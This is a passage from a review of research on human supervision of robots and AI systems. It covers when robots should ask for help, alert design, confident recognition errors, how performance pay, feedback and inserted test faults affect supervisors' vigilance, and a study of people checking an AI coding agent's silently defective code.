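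The study's main method learns from experience instead. The researchers trained it on 134 simulated missions, using the robot's recent movements and a map of nearby obstacles. The software predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and with help. It then sends an alert or carries on, choosing whichever has the higher estimated long-term value. In training, an alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11 points, and a needless one lost 1 point. These numbers set the balance between missed failures and needless requests, so a designer who wanted fewer interruptions could increase the penalty.

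A simpler experiment makes it possible to calculate when a request is worthwhile. In Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, 11 people supervised a simulated robot that collected groceries from shelves, while they also tracked a moving ball with a mouse. The team earned 3 points if the robot collected an item alone and lost 4 if it failed. It earned 1 point if the robot asked for help and none if the supervisor interrupted an attempt. Let p be the chance that the robot succeeds alone, and r the chance that the supervisor lets it try. The expected score for an attempt is

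r × (3 × p − 4 × (1 − p)) = r × (7p − 4)

A request earns 1 point, so the robot should try alone only if r × (7p − 4) is greater than 1, where r is the chance that the supervisor allows the attempt and p is the chance that it succeeds. With a clear path to the item, p was 0.96, and trying alone was better if the supervisor would allow it at least 37% of the time. With an obstacle in the way, p was 0.75, and the supervisor would have to allow it at least 80% of the time. A robot with a nervous supervisor should therefore ask for help more often, even if its ability is the same.

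The paper also includes a fitted formula for r, in which supervisors interrupt less when they trust the robot and are absorbed in the other task. For difficult items and a typical level of absorption, r falls below 80% when trust drops below about 3.4 on the study's 11-point scale. This calculation leaves out the points for tracking the ball and any effect of a request on later trust. Requests seem to do little damage to trust. Average trust was 7.4 after a success, 7.0 after a request, 6.6 after a failure and 6.2 after participants had interrupted the robot themselves. In a second experiment, Mangalindan and Srivastava found that a policy that used these models to plan ahead did better than a simpler one for most participants.

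The experimenters set the robot's chance of success, p, but a real robot has to estimate it. Suppose the robot estimates p at 0.96 when it is really 0.4, perhaps because it has mistaken a glass jar for a plastic one. It calculates an expected gain of 2.7 points if the supervisor allows the attempt, so it does not ask. The true expected result is a loss of 1.2 points.

### What alerts do for the supervisor

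At Aalborg University in Denmark, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024, *Show Me What's Wrong*) studied alerts by having novices supervise three or six simulated robots on a map. The novices earned points as an incentive to watch carefully. Every five seconds, a robot strayed from its planned route, and it might stop completely if it did not find its way back. In half of the conditions, a warning also appeared in a list beside the map.

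Participants were more likely to fixate on problems when the interface showed explicit warnings, and the difficulty of the task affected how willing they were to let the robots act on their own. Warnings may also draw attention away from robots without one. Software can detect a departure from a planned route because it can compare the robot's position with the route, but it has no such reference for an object that nobody knew was there. A supervisor who learns to look only where warnings appear may therefore become worse at finding failures that trigger no warning.

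*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* tested its learned alerts first in simulation and then with a physical robot. In the simulation, artificial users answered every alert at once. When their answers were expert-like, the robot explored an average of 232 square metres using the learned alerts and 199 using the simple rules. When the answers were novice-like, it explored 217 and 190. In 40 matched pairs of simulated situations, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help than without it. These results show that the alerts came at useful moments, but they don't account for the delay before a busy person responds.

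The physical trial included that delay. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised the Spot robot in three 10-minute sessions, accepting or rejecting its object labels. The sessions came in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from the simple rules and one with learned alerts.

| Average per session | No alerts | Simple rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
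| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts mainly reduced useless interruptions. Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful and nine useless alerts per session with the simple rules, compared with seven and four with the learned alerts. The robot recovered three seconds faster on average after a learned alert, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants did not trust the robot more or rate the alerts as more useful.

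Several participants found it difficult to watch the robot while checking labels and said that alerts reminded them to look back at it. The alerts could also help them check labels, because they would not need to keep glancing at the map. However, the study does not report how many wrong labels they caught, so it is unclear whether the lower workload improved their checking. It also does not report how often the robot needed help without asking, which is needed to calculate the alerts' detection rate.

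All the alerts concerned stalled or inefficient navigation, so a wrong label or a missed object would not trigger either type as long as the robot kept exploring new ground.

### Confident errors

A robot that asks for help whenever its confidence in a label is low cannot flag a confident error. Return to the example of ten robots that make 1,000 recognitions an hour, 20 of them wrong. Suppose the robots' confidence is accurate on average, so that about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are correct. The recognitions might then divide as follows:

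| Confidence | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 5 | 5 |
| 60% to 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 80% to 95% | 45 | 5 |
| Above 95% | 916 | 4 |

If the robots ask about every label with a confidence below 80%, they make 30 requests an hour and flag 11 of the 20 failures. Raising the limit to 95% increases this to 80 requests an hour and 16 flagged failures. At 15 seconds per answer, the supervisor then spends 20 minutes an hour on requests instead of 7.5. The other four failures are among the 920 labels with a confidence above 95%. To be sure of flagging them, the robots would have to ask about all 1,000 labels, and the supervisor would need more than four hours to answer the requests from each hour of work.

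The example favours the alerts because it assumes that the supervisor answers every request correctly and that the robot's confidence is accurate. People make mistakes when they answer such requests, including questions from a driverless car. Confidence is also hard to keep accurate in places unlike those in the training pictures. If a robot has never seen a survivor under a blanket, the shape may resemble a heap of clothes so closely that the robot labels it as one with high confidence, and the supervisor gets no warning of the error. An object that the robot misses altogether has no label and therefore no confidence score.

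Catching a robot's confident errors requires a check that does not rely on the same evidence and training. A heat camera might reveal a person under a blanket, or a second robot might see an arm from another angle. Disagreement between the two readings could trigger an alert even if both had high confidence. The heat camera would also cause some false alarms, for example when it detected a warm pipe under a pile of cloth.

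A second AI model can check the first, but its overall detection rate can be misleading. Suppose the second model catches 15 of the 20 failures in the example, or 75%. If its mistakes are unrelated to the robots' mistakes, it should catch about three of the four confident errors. If it learned from similar pictures, it might catch none of the confident errors and 15 of the 16 failures that the robots could have flagged themselves. A useful test would therefore separately measure how many confident errors the model caught and how many correct labels it wrongly rejected.

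A person watching the video can also provide an independent check. Team MARBLE's supervisor found five objects this way that the robots' software had missed. The supervisor had no alert showing where to look, so this kind of check depends on having time to watch robots that seem to be doing well.

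## Studies that pay supervisors for performance

Some researchers vary supervisors' pay for performance to find out whether money improves detection or slows its decline during a watch. Most robot studies use the same payment rule for everyone, which gives participants a reason to take an artificial task seriously. These studies cannot show the effect of the pay, but the rule still affects their results because it determines whether a participant gains more by reporting a doubtful case or by letting it pass.

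### Money and the vigilance decrement

In the experiments below, pay improved detection, at least at first, but it rarely slowed the decline over a watch. The earliest was part of a US Army programme at Fort Bliss, Texas, which ran 14 vigilance experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes the equipment, a circle of 20 red lamps that lit up in turn, four a second. The trainees sat in soundproof booths and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light. In the experiment on money, a lamp failed 12 times an hour, or once in 1,200 turns.

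Twenty trainees earned 20 cents for each signal they caught in a one-hour session and lost 20 cents for each one they missed. Another 20 worked without a reward. The paid trainees caught significantly more signals than the others in the first 20 minutes but no more in the remaining 40 minutes. After a break, both groups watched for another 90 minutes without any reward. The previously paid trainees began at the same level as the others but caught significantly fewer signals in the last hour.

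Bergum and Lehr conclude that money helps only briefly and that withdrawing it leaves people less motivated than if they had never received it. If so, a temporary bonus could do more harm than good. But each trainee had only four signals to catch in each 20-minute period of the paid session, so the results rest on few events. Trainees also lost no money for false reports, so they could earn the maximum by pressing the button constantly. Pressing even slightly more often would have produced more hits without better attention, and the results give only the hits.

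*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) used a payment rule without this loophole. Participants watched photographs fade into one another every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a key for cities, which made up 90% of the pictures, but not for mountains. They started with $18 and lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. They also lost 25 cents if they had missed the city just before a mountain, so they could not protect their pay by never pressing.

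An earlier study by the same group compared people who received no reward with people who could earn money or whose performance affected the length of the task. The rewards raised overall sensitivity, but sensitivity still fell just as fast over the session. Resource theory can explain this, since a reward does not restore attention that the task has used up. Another explanation, from the opportunity-cost model, is that other thoughts become relatively more attractive as the amount still at stake shrinks. Someone who can lose 25 cents on each of 72 mountains has $18 at stake at the start, $9 halfway through and almost nothing at the end.

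To separate the explanations, Esterman and colleagues made the whole $18 depend on a single mountain. They told participants that the mountain would appear at a random time, but it always came after 10 minutes, and the analysis covers only the minutes before it. The 72 participants, in four groups of 18, each did two sessions, and the analysis excluded one person. The table shows how much d′ changed per minute.

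| First session | Change in d′ per minute | Second session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No money | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

At −0.08 per minute, d′ falls by about 0.8 over 10 minutes, a substantial drop when the average is around 3. With one large loss at stake, sensitivity did not fall significantly in any second session. Practice alone does not explain this, because sensitivity still fell in the second session with small losses. In first sessions with the large loss, one group's sensitivity declined as usual and the other's did not decline significantly.

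These results count against a pure depletion theory. Esterman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance fell over two hours and recovered once the experimenters offered a reward. However, the large loss did not keep incentives constant. If the costly mountain is equally likely to appear at any time in a 12-minute session, the chance of it appearing in the next minute is 1 in 12 at the start and 1 in 2 after 10 minutes if it has not yet appeared. The expected stake for the next minute therefore rises from $1.50 to $9, while the small losses put about $1.80 a minute at stake throughout. Participants who knew roughly how long the session would last had a growing reason to concentrate, which may have offset a real loss of attention.

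The sessions were also very short compared with a supervisor's shift. A large stake that holds attention for 10 minutes may not hold it for two hours, especially if nothing happens and the supervisor begins to doubt that the costly event will occur.

### How penalties move the criterion

Penalties can change the detection rate without making anyone better at recognising failures. Return to the ten robots that make 1,000 recognitions an hour, 20 of them wrong, and the supervisor with a d′ of 2. When misses and false alarms cost the same, the ideal threshold is 49 and the supervisor catches about 17% of the failures. Now suppose that the supervisor loses 49 cents for each miss and 1 cent for each false alarm. The formula from the first section gives

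threshold = (0.98 ÷ 0.02) × (1 ÷ 49) = 1

This puts the threshold midway between the average correct reading and the average failure. Detection rises to about 84%, and false alarms rise from one or two an hour to about 155. The table shows the ideal threshold for other penalties.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Ideal threshold | Failures caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
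| Equal | 49 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.9 | 11.6 | 35.6 | 2 |
| 49 times | 1 | 16.8 | 155.5 | 2 |
| 200 times | 0.245 | 19.1 | 375.7 | 2 |

With penalties of 49 cents for a missed failure and 1 cent for a false alarm, a supervisor who kept the old threshold would lose an average of $8.13 an hour. Moving the threshold to 1 would cut the loss to $3.11. If clearer pictures also raised the supervisor's sensitivity (d′) to 3, the supervisor could catch 93% of the failures with about 65 false alarms and would lose $1.31.

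The penalties should also reflect the time that false alarms take. The supervisor with the threshold of 1 makes about 172 reports an hour. If each report takes 15 seconds to resolve, resolving them all takes 43 minutes of that hour.

Penalties can still raise measured sensitivity by making people look at more readings. The supervisor in the first section who checked only one reading in five had a measured d′ of about 0.9. If a penalty led that person to check every reading, the measured d′ would rise to 2, although their ability to recognise a failure would be the same. Similarly, the higher sensitivity in Esterman and colleagues' rewarded groups could be due to fewer lapses rather than sharper perception.

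### Payment rules in robot studies

Robot studies have paid people for performance on very different tasks. In *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people watched live video from small robots and clicked on views that contained an abnormal object, such as a skeleton. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023), participants decided in each round whether to watch a simulated robot or earn points by labelling images. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), people in an online study could drive a simulated robot past craters or let it drive itself.

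Two other studies used robot arms. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of an arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin, and bet on whether it would succeed next time. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants stood beside an arm that placed coloured shapes in holes. They pushed the arm towards the right hole when they thought it was going wrong.

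| Study | Participants | Payment rule | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 32, in pairs | 1 point for clicking an abnormal object, minus 3 for a normal one; $15 plus a bonus for the team's score | Team score and workload |
| Zahedi and Sreedharan | 79 | 100 points if the robot succeeds, 100 more for labelling images instead of watching, 50 for stopping a wrong plan, minus 200 if the robot fails; $10 plus 1 cent a point | Trust, time spent watching and the cost of the robot's plans |
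| Conlon and colleagues | 155 | 5 points per task, less 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each move by hand | Task outcome, trust and use of the robot's autonomy |
| Violette and colleagues | 326 | $2 of an initial $10 at stake on each bet, either on the robot or on a coin toss | Perceived reliability |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 60 | A promised bonus for each successful placement; everyone received the maximum | Timing and accuracy of corrections |

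Jo and colleagues penalised false alarms more heavily than misses because they wanted people to consider each click carefully. A pair that missed an object only failed to earn a point. In the ten-robot example, this rule would raise the ideal threshold to 147 and cut the ideal observer's detection rate to about 7%. The effect in the experiment was probably much smaller, since skeletons are easy to recognise. Still, the detection rate cannot be inferred from a high score, because a pair could score 372 with 372 correct clicks and no false alarms, or with 402 correct clicks and 10 false alarms.

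Jo and colleagues used the scores to test software that shifted cameras between the two people according to their workload. Average scores were 372 with a fixed division of cameras and about 403 with the two versions that used body sensors. The overall comparison gave a p-value of 0.0995, which is significant at the study's threshold of 0.10 but not at the usual 0.05.

Under Zahedi and Sreedharan's rule, a participant who watches the robot and stops every failure earns 100 − 50f points on average, where f is the chance that the robot fails if nobody stops it. A participant who labels images instead earns 200 − 400f on average, if a failure also forfeits the points for labelling. Watching therefore earns more only if f is above 100 ÷ 350, or about 29%. Participants who trusted the robot to fail less often than that could expect to earn more by ignoring it and labelling images.

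The analysis excluded participants who had watched the robot in three or fewer of the ten rounds, on the grounds that they had seen too little of it. This is reasonable in a study of how trust develops. But some of them may have watched so little because of the payment rule, so data from the remaining participants cannot be used to estimate how often supervisors neglect a robot when other work pays better.

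Conlon and colleagues deducted points when participants took control. Participants who drove 30 moves by hand lost 3 of the 5 points, the same deduction as for giving up, and kept 2. A robot that drives itself and fails with probability f earns 5 × (1 − f) points on average, so leaving it alone scores better than driving 30 moves by hand when f is below 60%. This rule suits a study of reliance on autonomy, but it gives people a reason not to step in. When the robot began by reporting its confidence that it would reach the goal, fewer tasks ended in failure and more people gave up in advance.

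A bet shows whether a person expects the robot to succeed. Anyone who puts its chance of success above 50% should bet on it, so someone who estimates 60% places the same bet as someone who estimates 99%. Violette and colleagues therefore combined the bet with a confidence rating to give a score from −5 to 5. The rating distinguishes between those two people, but it did not affect participants' pay.

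The score fell by 3.4 points on average after the arm failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze. It fell by only 0.7 when the arm put a stapler in the bin instead, and hardly changed when the arm binned a reusable thermos. The overall difference between failure types fell just short of the study's threshold for strong evidence. If the difference is real, people may forgive the kind of error that a perception failure causes as long as the robot moves smoothly.

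The thermos error also provided the study's closest equivalent to a detection rate. Of the people who saw it, 42% answered yes when asked whether the robot had put the plastic bottle in the bin. Some may not have noticed that the bottle was still on the table, while others may have accepted the thermos as a water bottle. Confidence recovered quickly. After two successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, although a robot that fails half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four.

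Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiment came closest to measuring both kinds of supervisory error. One version of the robot arm was on course to fail in 75% of its 64 placements and the other in 25%. People withheld more necessary corrections from the worse robot and made more unnecessary ones with the better robot. The researchers had expected people to miss more necessary corrections with the better robot, as theories of complacency predict. One possible reason for the result is effort, since the worse robot needed 48 corrections by hand and the better one only 16.

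Paying everyone the maximum did not weaken the incentive during the task, because participants learned of it only afterwards. It also ensured that nobody lost money for being assigned the worse robot. However, the promised bonus rewarded successful placements and did not penalise unnecessary corrections, so participants had little reason to avoid such corrections apart from the effort of pushing the arm.

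### Bastani and Cachon's model

A supervisor has little financial reason to check a robot that rarely fails. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Their work concerns people who check the output of an AI assistant, but the same reasoning applies to the supervisor of a robot. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general model.

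Let p be the chance that a robot's reading is wrong. The supervisor chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which has a cost of c(e) and gives a chance q(e) of catching an error. The final result is wrong only if the robot makes an error and the supervisor misses it, which has a chance of p × (1 − q(e)). The employer cannot observe effort and instead pays an amount R for each correct result. The supervisor's expected gain from one reading is

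R × (1 − p × (1 − q(e))) − c(e)

A little more effort increases the expected pay at the rate R × p × q′(e) and the cost at the rate c′(e), where the prime marks denote rates of change. The supervisor adds effort until the two are equal, so the employer must pay

R = c′(e) ÷ (p × q′(e))

To keep effort the same, which also keeps c′(e) and q′(e) the same, the employer has to raise R in proportion to 1/p. If the robot makes a tenth as many errors, the employer has to pay ten times as much for each correct result.

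Suppose checking a reading takes effort worth 1 cent and reveals any error. If the robots are wrong 2% of the time, a check changes the result once in 50 readings, so the supervisor must be paid at least 50 cents per correct result for checking to be worthwhile. At 1,000 readings an hour, that comes to $500 an hour for effort worth $10. If the robots are wrong only 0.2% of the time, the payment rises to $5,000 an hour. In both cases, nearly all the money pays for results that the robots would have got right without a supervisor.

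The model makes several assumptions:

- The supervisor cares only about money and effort, and knows how often the robot fails.
- Pay depends only on whether the results are correct, and it can never be negative.
- Each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and helps no more than the last.
- Full effort catches every error, and checking never turns a correct result into a wrong one.

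The problem can get worse without the last assumption. In the ten-robot example, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 reduces errors from 20 an hour to about 18. If the employer pays only for accuracy, a supervisor who checks 1,000 readings earns payment for about two more correct results than one who checks none. To cover $10 worth of effort, the employer would have to pay more than $5 per correct result, or over $5,000 an hour.

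More flexible rules can cost much less. The employer could pay $20 an hour and deduct 60 cents for each missed failure, without letting pay fall below zero. When robots make 20 errors an hour, a supervisor who never checks loses an average of $12 an hour, which is more than the $10 worth of effort saved. But if robots make only one error every five hours, the chance of at least one error in an hour is about 18%, so even a rule that takes the whole $20 for a miss creates an expected loss of only $3.60. The hourly pay at risk would have to exceed $55 to outweigh the effort of checking.

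Yin and colleagues prove that no rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem entirely. As p approaches zero, the required pay grows without limit. For complex rules, the proof guarantees only a slow minimum rate of growth, proportional to the logarithm of 1 ÷ p for someone who values every dollar equally. Longer pay periods can postpone the problem. Over a 40-hour week, the supervisor in the last example would face about eight errors, and a $60 deduction for each would again make checking worthwhile.

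Such deductions also require someone to discover the misses. If a robot fails silently and the supervisor overlooks the failure, the employer may never know. An employer who audits one reading in 20 would need deductions 20 times as large to create the same expected loss as auditing every reading would.

The model's assumption that people work only for money is too strong. The model predicts no effort from the unpaid trainees at Fort Bliss or from the participants who received no performance pay in Esterman and colleagues' experiment, but the trainees kept watching and the participants had an average d′ of 2.87. The model is more useful for predicting how the incentive to check changes as robots improve than for predicting how well a particular person will work.

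According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the paradox may lead organisations to delay adopting better AI, to let it run unsupervised, or to choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends systems whose weaknesses are predictable. If 18 of the 20 hourly failures occur among 100 readings taken in smoke, a check on one of those readings is 18% likely to find an error, so about 5.6 cents per correct result would cover the effort. The employer could then pay less than $6 an hour to catch 90% of the failures, compared with $500 to catch all of them.

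### Paying for tests or for effort

Inserted tests can keep the cost of supervision steady as robots improve. In Yin and colleagues' proposal, the employer makes the AI's output deliberately wrong in a random share of tasks, where the right answer is already known, and pays a bonus for each one the person corrects. If ρ is the share of tests and b is the bonus, someone who values every dollar equally chooses the effort at which

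ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The robots' own error rate, p, does not appear in this equation. If 2% of readings are tests and each caught test earns 60 cents, checking a reading earns the supervisor 1.2 cents on average and takes effort worth 1 cent. At 1,000 readings an hour, the bonuses cost $12 an hour, whether the robots make 20 errors of their own an hour or one a month.

The solution works only if people cannot tell the tests from ordinary readings. Otherwise, they can check only the tests. Yin and colleagues pay only for a correct final answer, so a person who labels data has to supply the right label. But a supervisor who only accepts or rejects a robot's labels could collect every bonus by rejecting all of them, unless the scheme also penalizes false alarms.

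In Esterman and colleagues' experiment, participants lost money if they responded wrongly to one particular mountain picture, which worked much like an inserted test. The experimenters knew the right response, participants did not know when the picture would appear, and other errors did not affect the payment. Sensitivity held steady in practised participants, which gives some support to the idea of paying supervisors for their performance on inserted tests. But the experiment tied the whole payment to one event, while a regular programme of test faults would spread it over many.

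An employer who can observe effort does not need to pay for accuracy. If the interface recorded every genuine check, the employer could pay slightly more than 1 cent for each one, and the cost would stay near $10 an hour no matter how rarely the robots failed. Software can record which pictures a supervisor opened and for how long, and an eye tracker can record where the supervisor looked. These records are imperfect measures of effort, because someone can open or look at a picture without thinking about it.

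A separate experiment in the Fort Bliss programme used a simpler way to observe effort. A lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each of 20 trainees about four times during a watch of two and a quarter hours, while another 20 worked without visits. The visited trainees generally caught more signals throughout the watch, although their detection rate also fell after the first 25 minutes. The visitor's rank made no significant difference.

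Bergum and Lehr counted these visits, rest breaks, and having two people watch together as their three most effective measures, and did not include money. However, the officers also pointed out missed signals during the visits, so the visits cannot show the effect of observation alone.

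## Studies that give supervisors feedback and test faults

Psychologists use the term knowledge of results for information about which signals a person caught, missed or falsely reported during a watch. The officers at Fort Bliss gave their trainees this kind of feedback. Like a bonus, it may encourage people to try harder, but it can also teach them what a failure looks like. Whoever gives the feedback has to know which of the robot's readings were wrong. Experimenters know because they created the failures. An employer can do the same by inserting artificial failures, called test faults, into the supervisor's work.

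### What feedback can change

Immediate feedback on each response is best suited to teaching recognition. For example, if a supervisor accepts the label "clothes" and the screen then outlines the survivor under the blanket, the supervisor can see which details revealed the survivor while the picture is still in view. Sensitivity may rise as a result.

A running score, such as "6 of 10 failures caught", gives supervisors feedback during the watch but does not show which readings were wrong, so it teaches them little about what failures look like. It can still motivate them or show them that their performance is slipping. It can also change their criterion for reporting a failure, since someone who learns of many misses has a reason to report more doubtful cases. A summary after the session can include replays of particular mistakes, but it comes too late to help during that watch.

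Training that shows supervisors a robot's failures can help them recognize such failures and correct their expectations of the robot. A supervisor who has watched the robot label a survivor as clothes knows it can make that mistake. But if half the readings in training are wrong, the supervisor may start the job rejecting far too many correct ones.

The formula used to score supervisors also affects how often they report failures. In the example of 20 failures among 1,000 readings, a supervisor who never reports anything judges 98% of the readings correctly, while one with the midway threshold judges 84% correctly. Displaying overall accuracy therefore encourages supervisors not to report. If the display shows the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, the supervisor who never reports scores 0 and the one with the midway threshold scores 68, the highest score possible with a d′ of 2. That formula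 doesn't account for how rare failures are, so it encourages supervisors to report much more often than they should to minimise total errors.

### Whether gains outlast the feedback

In *Knowledge Of Results In A Monitoring Task* (1962), Earl Wiener gave participants no feedback, partial feedback or full feedback on the first day of a task like Mackworth's clock test, then measured which effects carried over. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) counts this among several studies in which people who had received feedback still did better after it stopped.

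In another study, soldiers who had trained with feedback to detect improvised bombs later outperformed soldiers who had trained without it, but their performance still declined during the test. Warm and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on reaction times. Training with feedback may therefore improve a supervisor's performance at the start of a watch without preventing the decline that follows.

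Gains may also fail to carry over to a different task. Wiener argued in 1967 that vigilance training is mostly general, so practice on one task should help with another. Szalma (1997) describes a challenge to this view from Becker, Warm and Dember, who distinguished tasks in which people compare things on the screen from tasks in which they compare what they see with a remembered standard. A robot supervisor may have to do both. Supervisors can check a label against a picture by comparing the two on the screen, but they need memory to notice that a camera has become blurrier since the morning, so training on labels might not help them notice the blur.

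Feedback can cover hits, misses, false alarms or all three. *Training for vigilance* (Szalma, Hancock and colleagues, 2006) reports that feedback on all three together improved performance in earlier studies. This combination is useful for supervisors because feedback on misses alone encourages them to report more, while feedback on false alarms alone encourages them to report less. However, Robison and colleagues list a study by Szalma's group among the exceptions in which feedback did not improve performance or carry over to a later test.

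Telling people beforehand that a signal is coming may work even better than feedback. In an early experiment with a simple listening task, trainees learned more from these cues than from feedback on their answers, mainly because they made fewer false reports. In related work, training with cues alone was about as effective as training with both cues and signals. Those trainees had apparently learned when to expect signals rather than what they sounded like, which would be of little use to a supervisor who has to recognise a robot's wrong labels.

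### Information or encouragement

To separate the two, Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, had students watch two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and press a key when the digits were equal or differed by one. One group saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" and their response time. A second group saw a happy face after a hit and an angry one after an error. Three comparison groups saw a neutral face, the word "Saved" and nothing, respectively.

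The group given detailed information responded faster than the group given no feedback, but not significantly faster than the groups shown faces or the word "Saved". This is thin evidence for Diaz and Hancock's conclusion that feedback works mainly through the quality of its information. None of the feedback significantly changed hits or false alarms either. Detection improved during the session when all groups were pooled, so there was no decline for feedback to prevent, and the 119 students may have found the task too easy.

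Robison and colleagues used a harder task and gave scores only at intervals. Students watched for zeros among Ds and backward Ds. Each character flashed for 40 milliseconds, and one in six was a zero. After each block of about a minute and a half, everyone had a 10-second pause. Half the students also saw their score for the block, which was the hit rate minus the false alarm rate.

In the first experiment, with 595 students and five blocks, d′ fell by 0.17 per block for students who saw no scores and by 0.03 for those who did. Part of this difference came from an improvement just after the first score appeared. In the second experiment, with 99 students and 10 blocks, the fitted results imply that d′ fell by about 0.12 per block without scores and 0.06 with them. Students who saw scores also caught about 13 percentage points more of the zeros, with no significant difference in false alarms.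 Depleted attention does not easily explain these results, because both groups had the same amount of rest.

The third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, was meant to test whether the benefit lasts. One group saw scores throughout, another saw them only during the first half, and a third never saw them. The scores had no detectable effect even while students were receiving them, so the experiment could not show whether a benefit lasts. All three groups reported the same drop in motivation.

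Robison and colleagues then compared students by their results on reasoning tests and found that feedback scores helped those with lower results most. They suggest that people with higher results already notice when their performance slips. This analysis was unplanned, and the students with higher results were mostly at a different university and used a different laboratory. The third experiment also excluded 26 people from the group whose feedback stopped halfway, but only a few from each of the other groups.

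### False feedback

In several vigilance experiments of the 1960s, feedback helped participants even though it was unrelated to their performance. False feedback cannot teach people to recognise a signal, so it presumably made them try harder, watch themselves more closely or change their criterion for reporting one.

In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) measured false alarms as well as misses. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a tumour. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. Another group read that they were missing about 16%, and a third received no feedback.

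People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer tumours than the others but raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly, but they used a more relaxed criterion for reporting a tumour. They also reported less effort and motivation than people who believed they were doing well, so discouraging feedback can change behaviour without making people feel more motivated. Praise had no measurable effect on detection.

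In a second experiment, the discouraging feedback covered both misses and false alarms. Participants raised more false alarms than people without feedback, and their misses did not fall significantly. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest improvement. In a separate experiment, reading about the harm caused by wrong diagnoses reduced misses without a significant rise in false alarms. This suggests that explaining the stakes honestly may help more than giving people a false score.

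A supervisor who received a false score, such as 40% of failures missed, would also get a wrong idea of how often the robot fails. Once they discovered the deception, accurate scores might lose their effect too.

### Reviewing a mission with the supervisor

Reviews after a mission can show people their mistakes. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, 66 people supervised two simulated robotic vehicles that searched for yellow vehicles among blue and red ones. When a robot detected an object, it paused for five seconds and decided whether to flag the object. It sometimes flagged the wrong one, and the participant had to remove the flag.

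After the first mission, an experimenter went over four moments with each participant and explained the right response. One group watched a replay in the new interface, which coloured the hazards on the road, outlined each vehicle to show whether it was driving itself, and displayed the participant's own steering and button presses. A second group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third heard only a description. All participants then supervised a second mission on a new map.

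Average performance on the study's score rose from 8.7 to 10.4, with no significant difference between the review formats. Every group received a review, so practice alone could explain the improvement. The score also combined the time spent on interventions with the number of correct flagging decisions, and each mission had only four flagging decisions. The score therefore does not show whether people became better at catching the robots' wrong flags.

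According to the abstract, the new interface improved situation awareness more than the other formats did, but the overall comparison does not support this. Average gains were 19% with the interface, 10% with the recording and 20% with the spoken description (p = 0.64). Among the 28 people who had started below average, the gains were 72%, 22% and 42%. These differences were not statistically significant either (p = 0.10), although they may justify a larger trial with people who struggle at first.

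### Silent defects in computer code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), a study of software agents, directly compared silent and visible failures. Thirty-six people asked an AI coding agent to write short Python functions and then decided whether to accept them. They did three tasks in each of two rounds. In one task the code was correct, in another it failed the supplied checks, and in the third it passed them despite a hidden defect. One such defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

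Participants saw their results after the first round. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in that round and 18 of 35 in the next. They did extra checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first and 54% in the second. One participant said that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect a trap, so seeing their results may have changed what people expected of the agent. Practice could also explain the improvement, since no group went without the feedback.

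Feedback did not significantly improve participants' judgement of their own work. Their average confidence on tasks with silent defects was 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve the defect.

Task order also seemed to affect whether participants resolved silent defects. They resolved 12 of 24 that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. But these figures come from only 12 and 6 people, respectively, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

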